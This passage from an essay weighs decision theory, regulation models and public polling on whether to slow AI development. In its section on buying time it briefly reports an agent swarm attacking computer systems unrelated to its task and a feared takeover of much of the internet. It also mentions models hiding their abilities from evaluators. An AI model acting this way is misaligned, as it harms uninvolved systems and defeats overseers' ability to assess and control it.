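The two figures for individual deaths differ because Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, while Carlsmith divides annual deaths by the world's population. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high. The last row is for someone who cares mainly about whether civilization survives, and who can wait much longer because a civilization outlives its members.

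The speed of research matters as much as whose interests count. If research removed only a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the first year of delay would reduce the danger by two percentage points, which is too little to make even that year worthwhile on Bostrom's figure. High danger alone therefore doesn't justify delay, at least for people who would die without superintelligence.

Carlsmith favours a delay of at least a few years under ideal conditions but criticises people who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. In the example, the danger is still 2.7% after the seven-year delay. Waiting until it fell to 0.1% would take 19 years, and more people would die during the last 12 of those years than the extra safety would be expected to save.

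Bostrom's model has the strange implication, which Carlsmith also points out, that people alive today should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, because the model assumes a long life afterward is worth so much. They should presumably refuse to cross busy roads, for example. Almost nobody lives like this, and it isn't obvious that everyone is making a mistake.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

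A regulator who wants to wait and learn faces developers who know more about their systems and have more to gain from going ahead. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask how the regulator should act without knowing what the developers will discover.

In their model, a developer raises the level of a technology step by step. A higher level means more research or wider use, and nobody can lower it. Higher levels are better if the technology is safe and worse if it is harmful. The regulator and the developer initially agree on how likely the technology is to be safe. The developer learns everything the regulator learns and perhaps more, but is more willing to take risks, for example because others will bear much of the harm.

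The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any level, and can revise the scheme as evidence comes in. It judges each scheme by its worst result across everything the developer might learn. Under the best scheme, the developer pays no tax up to a limit and may not go beyond it. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence. The regulator raises the limit after good news and lowers it after bad news.

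The proof has two main steps:

1. No scheme can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the project itself, since the developer may turn out to know nothing extra.
2. The limit guarantees at least that result. If the developer goes all the way to the limit, the outcome is the same as if the regulator had been in charge. If the developer stops earlier, it must have learned something bad enough to deter even someone more willing to take risks, so the regulator would have wanted to stop too.

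Paying the developer to continue up to the same limit would keep this guarantee. But outside the worst case, a subsidy never does better than the untaxed limit and sometimes does worse, because a developer paid to continue may do so despite bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the complaint that some financial regulators became cheerleaders for the firms they supervised in "regulatory sandboxes", schemes that let firms test new products under relaxed rules. A tax may instead stop work that both sides would want to continue.

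A tax without a limit can also fail in a more dangerous way. Suppose everyone thinks a technology is 80% likely to be safe. The developer will take a second step only if it is at least 85% sure of safety and a third only if it is at least 90% sure, while the regulator would want to be 95% sure before either step. If nobody learns anything, the developer stops after the first step.

Now suppose a harmful technology has some chance of causing a visible accident at each stage. If no accident happens, the developer becomes a little more confident. In the worst case, its confidence rises to 85% and then to 90%, each time just enough for it to continue. A harmful technology would then reach the second step 71% of the time and the third 44% of the time. Learning makes the outcome worse for the regulator, because the developer becomes confident enough to continue without learning enough to justify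 it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". They think it fits AI, where a catastrophe might come without smaller accidents to warn people.

Small differences in attitudes to risk can have large effects. In one example with a simple tax, the regulator's γ is 2. The worst case is bad but limited if the developer's γ is 1.6, but at 1.4 it gets worse without limit as the technology becomes more powerful. A fixed maximum level prevents this.

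The scheme also avoids the kind of broken promise that maxmin expected utility led to in the example of a pause and safety tests. The regulator has no reason to encourage a developer that stops early to continue. If the developer reaches the limit, the regulator still can't rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic, so it has no reason to remove the limit unless its own evidence improves. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only scheme that stays consistent over time in this way while giving equally good guarantees whatever developers may learn and however much risk they may like.

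This rule assumes the worst case only about what developers will learn and how much risk they like. The regulator has a single probability that the technology is dangerous, so the result is a conditional cap and not a ban, although the cap would be zero if that probability were high enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who maximises expected utility, with no worst-case reasoning, will also set a fixed maximum in some cases, if its probabilities are spread widely enough over what developers might learn and want.

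The closest existing example is drug testing. A company first gives a drug to a few people, then to more, and either the company or the regulator can stop the trials between phases. Regulators can learn a lot from these trials because they can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. It is much less clear what they can learn from today's AI models about those of five years from now. If the regulator learns nothing, the cap never moves and permanently bans anything above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore discuss regulators who pay to find evidence instead of waiting for it. They also say that worst-case rules are often a poor guide to policy and that regulators can set limits too strictly or too loosely.

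*Technology Speed Limits* extends the model by letting people learn from the passage of time as well as from building. The best policy is then to cap how far the technology can advance in each period. The paper also allows for research that makes a harmful technology safe, which is harder once the technology has reached a large scale. A slower pace then gives people time both to find out whether the technology is dangerous and to make it less so.

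### Buying time in practice

Two prominent arguments for buying time come from Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic is one of the companies they would slow down. A slowdown could cost it revenue, but a rule that held every company to the same pace could also protect its position. Amodei says openly that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Both interests are relevant to judging the arguments.

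Carlsmith's strongest recommendation is to "build the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow AI if the evidence comes to require it. This is option value in its purest form. Suppose that monitoring AI chips and negotiating a treaty would cost 2, and that there is a 5% chance of people later discovering that the next systems would cause a catastrophe. If the brakes then worked only half the time, they would save

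0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25

on average. Someone who opposes slowing AI today could accept this argument. Employees of several leading AI companies made a similar request in a July 2026 statement, which Reece (2026) quotes, saying that society "may need the option to buy time".

Amodei went further in September 2026 and argued for slowing AI development, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown.

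In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws that include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Training would continue throughout the plan, which begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a worldwide agreement.

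This is close to the moving limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, though Amodei reaches it without a theory of worst cases. Carlsmith also prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability over a single pause followed by a return to racing. The evaluators would help with enforcement. They would also give the regulator some of the developer's private evidence, so under the theory the limit could rise sooner when that evidence was good.

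### What would a slowdown have to teach?

Amodei says that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it, and that people are wrong to treat it as fixed. If so, a slowdown could be worthwhile even if nobody learned how large the danger was. In the first example, suppose that researchers use the delay to repair dangerous systems and the government then builds whatever they produce. Waiting is better than building now if the repairs succeed in more than about 35% of the cases in which the systems would have been dangerous.

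It is hard to say whether extra time would reduce the risk much. Amodei believes that a year or two could reduce it greatly because current models offer so much insight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a more pessimistic view, held by some computer scientists, that safety tests on sufficiently capable planning systems would probably be either dangerous or uninformative. A system may behave well only because it is too weak to do otherwise, and a stronger one may do harm during the test.

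The length of the delay depends on who is supposed to do the research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are scarce and slow, so a hard problem could take them a very long time. He would rather have AI systems do most of the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt people are currently clever enough to solve the problem, would use the delay to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for those people to do the research.

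A delay that long may not be possible. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would work on algorithms, with less computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

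The most useful questions are those that researchers could answer within a few years and whose answers would change what governments do. For example, researchers might find out whether training that makes today's models honest still works on models twice as capable, or how often evaluators detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Good results would be a reason to raise the limit, and bad ones a reason to keep it. If a government would go ahead whatever the results, waiting would have no option value, though the government might still gain from research that made the systems safer.

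## Do the public's reasons match those that decision theory offers?

People may want AI slowed down because they dislike unknown odds, think a catastrophe is likely, fear for their jobs, distrust AI companies, or want to wait until researchers know more. The reason matters for policy because a guarantee of paid retraining might satisfy a worker who fears losing a job but would do nothing for someone who fears extinction.

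### What people say they want

A poll of 2,140 people, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September 2026, found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys about regulation and AI's expected effects, neither of which included a question about the pace of AI development.

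Two more polls come from organisations that campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's own poll of likely voters recruited through opt-in web panels. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
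|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | September 2026, 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 US adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
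| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Do you support slow, heavily regulated development? | Nearly three-quarters do |
| Bryson Gillette | Same | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds do |

It is hard to disagree that companies should be able to control a machine before they build it. The statement also mentions no drawbacks, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how much delay voters would accept. The AI Policy Institute learned more by asking voters to choose between policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Standards slow AI only if meeting them delays a release, so many of these voters may care more about making AI safer than about delaying it.

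A pause "until safety is proven" resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Supporters of the pause may disagree about what counts as proof. Some might accept three months of testing, while others might want to wait decades.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary regulations, which differed in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they were national or international. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and too weak to be statistically significant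 in China.

A 12-point gap is much smaller than the 74-point gap between 82% and 8%, partly because many of the pairs had the same aim, and probably also because respondents often had to give up something they valued. The study had no question about pace, so it doesn't show whether people in other countries share the American view that AI is moving too fast.

### A high estimate of the danger

The closest study of who wants AI slowed is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It analyses a mid-2023 survey that asked 1,099 US adults about their support for public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI. The table shows how much support changed when each attitude rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the other attitudes and demographic factors stayed the same.

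| Attitude | Change in support for slowing AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Thinks AI is dangerous | +0.49 |
| Trusts the government | +0.16 |
| Trusts AI companies | −0.14 |
| Trusts AI technology | −0.18 |

This is roughly what expected utility theory recommends, since people who see more danger should want more caution. In the example of fast and slow AI, anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe above 3.6% should prefer slow AI, however they feel about unknown odds. Many Americans may put the chance well above that. About half of the people in the Bryson Gillette poll thought advanced AI built without proper safeguards was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity. Significant harm could fall far short of extinction, but people who expect it don't need ambiguity aversion to justify caution.

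However, the measure of perceived danger that Bullock and colleagues used might include some ambiguity aversion. It combined one statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction with three that AI may harm the respondent, people in the USA, and future generations. Someone with no idea of the odds could easily agree that AI "may" harm people. Respondents did agree more with these three statements, which scored between 4.4 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale, than with the one about extinction, which scored 3.9. It is also possible that wanting AI slowed makes people readier to call it dangerous, rather than the reverse.

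### Jobs

About eight in ten adults in the September 2026 poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentions the killer robots in *Terminator* and says of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land." A single question about pace can't separate these worries, since one person can have all of them.

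People expect AI to do harm in several ordinary ways. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 69% expected it to be bad for privacy over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. Medical research was the exception, with 57% expecting a good effect. Many people who want AI slowed may therefore be thinking of harms they regard as likely, whereas the theory of precaution mostly deals with disasters whose chances nobody knows.

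*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which worries move people most. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States saw sets of four messages about AI, drawn at random from 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst.

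The researchers, who come from foundations and a campaign agency, wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Their method shows only which messages people find more compelling than others. A person could be very worried about extinction and still pick a message about jobs. The paper itself cites polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

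Fear for jobs is a good reason to want AI to slow down, because workers would have more time to find other work. Expected utility theory can count this benefit without a special rule for catastrophes or unknown odds. But the argument applies to how quickly employers adopt AI as much as to how quickly companies develop it. Employers could replace many people with systems that already exist, and pausing development of more capable ones would not stop them.

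### Distrust of companies

Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. 42% of respondents thought that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites earlier work by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway that links negative attitudes toward AI to distrust of corporations.

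The evidence on whether distrust makes people want regulation is mixed. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Bullock and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the creators of AI put safety before profit and whether they can control what they build, which are more specific questions than whether people generally trust technology companies.

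Distrust is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion, just as a used-car buyer's wariness doesn't. A favorable report from independent auditors should end the distrust, if people trust the auditors.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) offers a different explanation, finding that support for legal requirements depends largely on whether people think current European Union rules go far enough. This doesn't explain much, because thinking the rules are too weak is almost the same as wanting stronger ones.

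### General risk aversion

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found that people who were more averse to everyday risks were more supportive of AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the wish for slower AI came from a cautious temperament. They surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021 and analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which estimates how several attitudes are related at once. People who were sceptical of new technology in general tended to be less supportive of the use of AI.

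One possible explanation is that cautious people see AI as a way to avoid other dangers. Before answering, respondents read short descriptions of particular uses, including software that detects diseases earlier and self-driving cars that might prevent accidents. The survey also took place before ChatGPT, when few people were thinking about a race to build superintelligence. Someone can also support the use of AI while wanting its development to go more slowly.

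A more recent study points in the other direction. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, reports that women see more risk in AI than men do, mainly because they are more averse to risk in general and more exposed to the risks of AI. *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes an experiment from the same research. Participants read about an employer considering generative AI and learned the chance, from 100% down to 30%, that it would create more jobs than it destroyed. As the chance fell, support fell more among women than among men. But participants knew the odds, so the experiment measured attitudes to risk rather than to ambiguity.

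The evidence on benefits is more consistent. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that technology students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, yet supported government regulation just as strongly. Members of the public who expected to benefit from AI were much more willing than others to see it used, but their support for regulating it was not much lower. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

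Ambiguity aversion is most likely to matter among optimists like these, who might dislike the unknown odds of disaster. They might also think that sensible rules have few drawbacks, or that AI will turn out well because of regulation.

### Do people who dislike unknown odds want slower AI?

Lundgren and Tallberg came close to asking about ambiguity when they asked how predictable AI's consequences are for society. People who answered "unpredictable" had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, which fits the idea that unknown odds make people cautious. But people who think AI is dangerous also had a stronger preference for safety, and the researchers compared the two groups separately. If most people who find AI unpredictable also find it dangerous, perceived danger alone could explain both results. A person can also find something unpredictable while knowing the exact odds, as with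 a roulette wheel.

Most people don't say they are unsure where AI is heading. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, only 9% were unsure whether AI's effect on the country would be good or bad, while 26% were unsure about its effect on household utility bills and 30% about its effect on competition with China. But someone can expect a bad result without being confident about how likely it is.

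If people were cautious because they felt ignorant, we might expect those who know most about AI to be the least worried. Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 67% thought significant harm was very likely without safeguards, compared with 30% of the low scorers. But people earned points for knowing things like the fact that AI can deceive humans, so the high scorers knew some of the reasons to worry. Of the people who *described* themselves as having advanced knowledge, 46% supported development without restrictions, an unusually high share. This fits Heath and Tversky's finding that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they know about. It also fits the simpler explanation that people who work with AI tend to like it.

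Psychologists have measured attitudes to ambiguity and to AI in the same people, but with questionnaires instead of bets. Hitsuwari and Takano (2025), in *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*, surveyed 554 people in Japan. Those who were more uncomfortable with ambiguity tended to fear AI more, but they were no less accepting of it after controlling for that fear. Discomfort with ambiguity and several other attitudes together accounted for only about 13% of the differences in fear. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites an earlier link between discomfort with ambiguity and negative attitudes to robots. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, study intolerance of uncertainty and fear of AI among young Arab adults.

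These questionnaires may not measure the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg described. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* compared questionnaire scores with choices between lotteries in a group of about 50 people. Participants who reported more intolerance of uncertainty chose the lottery with unknown odds slightly *more* often. Questionnaire scores had no significant link to the attitudes to ambiguity that the researchers estimated from participants' choices. A person may hate open-ended situations, such as waiting for a medical result, without minding a bet on an urn whose contents are unknown.

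No published study appears to have measured ambiguity aversion with bets and also asked the same people whether AI should slow down, so nobody yet knows how much of the public's wish to slow AI comes from aversion to unknown odds. The best-supported explanation is that people think the danger is high, and distrust and fear for jobs probably also contribute.

### An experiment that would separate the reasons

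Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes a 2018 survey of about 530 investors in the Netherlands that measured risk aversion and ambiguity aversion separately. It covered a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and Bitcoin, and participants could win a prize that depended on their answers. Researchers could run a similar study on AI.

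1. Participants bet on some AI event in the near future, such as whether a large company will postpone a model for safety reasons within six months. For each participant, the researchers find the known chance of winning that she considers as good as a bet on "yes", and the known chance that she considers as good as a bet on "no".
2. Participants choose between lotteries with known odds, which measures their risk aversion.
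3. Participants read about an advanced AI project and choose between going ahead and a five-year delay. Some read that experts all put the chance of a disaster at 5%, some that experts' estimates run from 1% to 9% and average 5%, and some that experts all put it at 9%. The researchers also vary how many jobs would disappear and whether a company or a public agency runs the project.

The bets distinguish pessimism from ambiguity aversion. Suppose one participant considers a bet on "yes" as good as a 60% chance of winning, and a bet on "no" as good as a 40% chance. These add up to 100%, so she has an opinion about the event but no dislike of unknown odds. Another participant's figures are 50% and 35%, which add up to only 85%. The missing 15 points measure how much she dislikes betting on the event either way.

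If unknown odds matter, more people should choose the delay when the experts' estimates run from 1% to 9% than when they all agree on 5%. The difference should be largest among people with many missing points in the bets. Comparing the groups who read 5% and 9% would show the effect of a higher known danger, and the other variations would show the effects of jobs and distrust. The researchers should also ask participants for their own estimate of the danger, because people who read a range might remember mainly the 9% and want a delay because they think the danger is high.

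### Consent to danger

People whose lives are at stake may be entitled to a say, whatever their reasons. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with an AI company deciding whether to release a powerful new model. The benefits and the possible harm are both much greater than in the taxi, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of harm, and the company hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

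The passengers know the odds exactly, so the argument for consent doesn't depend on ambiguity. If every expert agreed that a new model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people could still object that nobody had asked them. Unknown odds make informed consent harder to define, but they don't rule it out. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can consent to unknown dangers as long as someone tells them that the dangers are unknown.

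It is harder to say how eight billion people could consent. If each person had a veto, nobody could build a railway, let alone an AI system. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, holds that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore argues for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

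Elections would be a clumsy way to ask the question even if both conditions held. In the September 2026 poll, 39% of adults trusted neither American party to do a good job on AI, so many voters may have had no candidate who could express their view. Slowing AI also exposes people to danger without their consent. A patient who might have been saved by a drug that AI would have discovered has as good a claim to be asked as someone who fears extinction. The argument for consent supports giving the public a say over the pace of AI, but it isn't a reason to choose a slower one.

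### Should regulators copy the public's dislike of unknown odds?

Even if the experiment showed that ambiguity aversion explains part of the public's wish for slower AI, governments would still have to decide whether to act on it. The economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argue that ambiguity aversion distorts drug regulation. In an invented example, an old drug kills 10 of every 100,000 patients. A new drug works just as well and is equally likely to kill none or 16 of every 100,000. The new drug is the better choice because it kills 8 on average. A regulator who looks only at the worst case will keep the old drug, and on average two more patients in every 100,000 will die.

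The distortion is worse if doctors can learn. Suppose that after treating 100,000 patients they will know which kind of drug the new one is. They will then keep it if it is safe and return to the old drug if it isn't, so the expected number of deaths among the next 100,000 patients is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Over both groups, trying the new drug leads to 13 expected deaths, compared with 20 for the old one. The unknown odds are an advantage here because the new drug may turn out to be much better than the old one, and doctors can abandon it if it doesn't.

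The comparison applies well to a tool that reads X-rays, because hospitals can try it on some patients and withdraw it if it makes too many mistakes. It doesn't apply well to AI that might cause human extinction, since nobody would be left to use what people had learned. A regulator who takes Viscusi and Zeckhauser's criticism seriously could therefore ignore the public's ambiguity aversion for most uses of AI and still hesitate over systems whose failures people could not survive.

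If the public's ambiguity aversion is a mistake, the government has little reason to adopt it. An official who found that voters favoured a policy because of an error in arithmetic should explain the error. Halevy's experiment suggests that some ambiguity aversion is an error of this kind. But where the aversion is an attitude a rational person may hold, a democratic government would need a reason to replace its citizens' attitude with its own.

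Even a government that wanted to copy the public's attitude to ambiguity would find it hard to work out what that attitude recommends, because results from the same experiment can support opposite choices. In the experiment, by Kocher and colleagues, the median participant who wasn't neutral treated an unknown 50% chance of winning like a known 43%. If she was considering every possible mix of chips, her pessimism was 0.57 on alpha-maxmin's scale. A government that shared it would choose fast AI, since choosing slow requires 0.71. But people in the same experiment treated an unknown 10% chance of losing like a known 15%. If the government likewise raised its middle estimate of 2.55% by half, the result would be about 3.8%, just enough to choose slow. Both calculations apply results from small bets far beyond their intended use.

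### Choosing for people with different attitudes

Citizens also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström doesn't name a figure but thinks the present risk is far above any he would accept.

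Johanna Thoma distinguishes several possible rules for taking risks on behalf of others. We might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, there might be one attitude that everybody should use, or we might have to defer to the person we are choosing for. Deference is attractive when a doctor chooses for a single unconscious patient whose wishes the family knows. A government choosing the pace of AI can't defer to everybody, because people's attitudes to risk differ and they all get the same pace.

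When deferring to a person's own attitude to risk gives no answer, Buchak's rule is to choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If we gamble with someone's interests and lose, they can complain that they would never have taken that chance. Buchak developed this rule for risks with known probabilities, but someone who thinks ambiguity aversion is also reasonable could extend it to risks with unknown probabilities.

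Suppose that 60% of citizens weight the best and worst cases equally, and the other 40% give the worst case a weight of 0.9.

| Whose attitude the government uses | Value of fast | Value of slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's (0.5) | 72.0 | 66.3 | Fast |
| The average (0.66) | 63.3 | 62.0 | Fast |
| The most cautious citizens' (0.9) | 50.4 | 55.7 | Slow |

Everyone here has the same evidence and agrees on how much each outcome matters. The policy depends entirely on how the government combines their attitudes, and Buchak's rule lets a cautious minority decide for everyone.

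That is easier to accept when there is a safe option. The hikers in Pettigrew's example lose only a climb by turning back. If AI is delayed, the more adventurous citizens may lose much more, and some of them may be seriously ill. They can also complain that the government risked their lives by waiting. When delay is dangerous too, Buchak's rule still requires a government to be cautious, but slowing AI may no longer be the most cautious policy.

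A government could let the public decide how cautious to be and use evidence to estimate the danger. This is sensible because voters are the best judges of which chances they are willing to take, but not of how AI systems behave. It might still disappoint many people who want AI slowed. If they want this mainly because they think a catastrophe is likely, a government that shared their attitude to unknown odds but thought the danger was smaller could still choose fast AI development.
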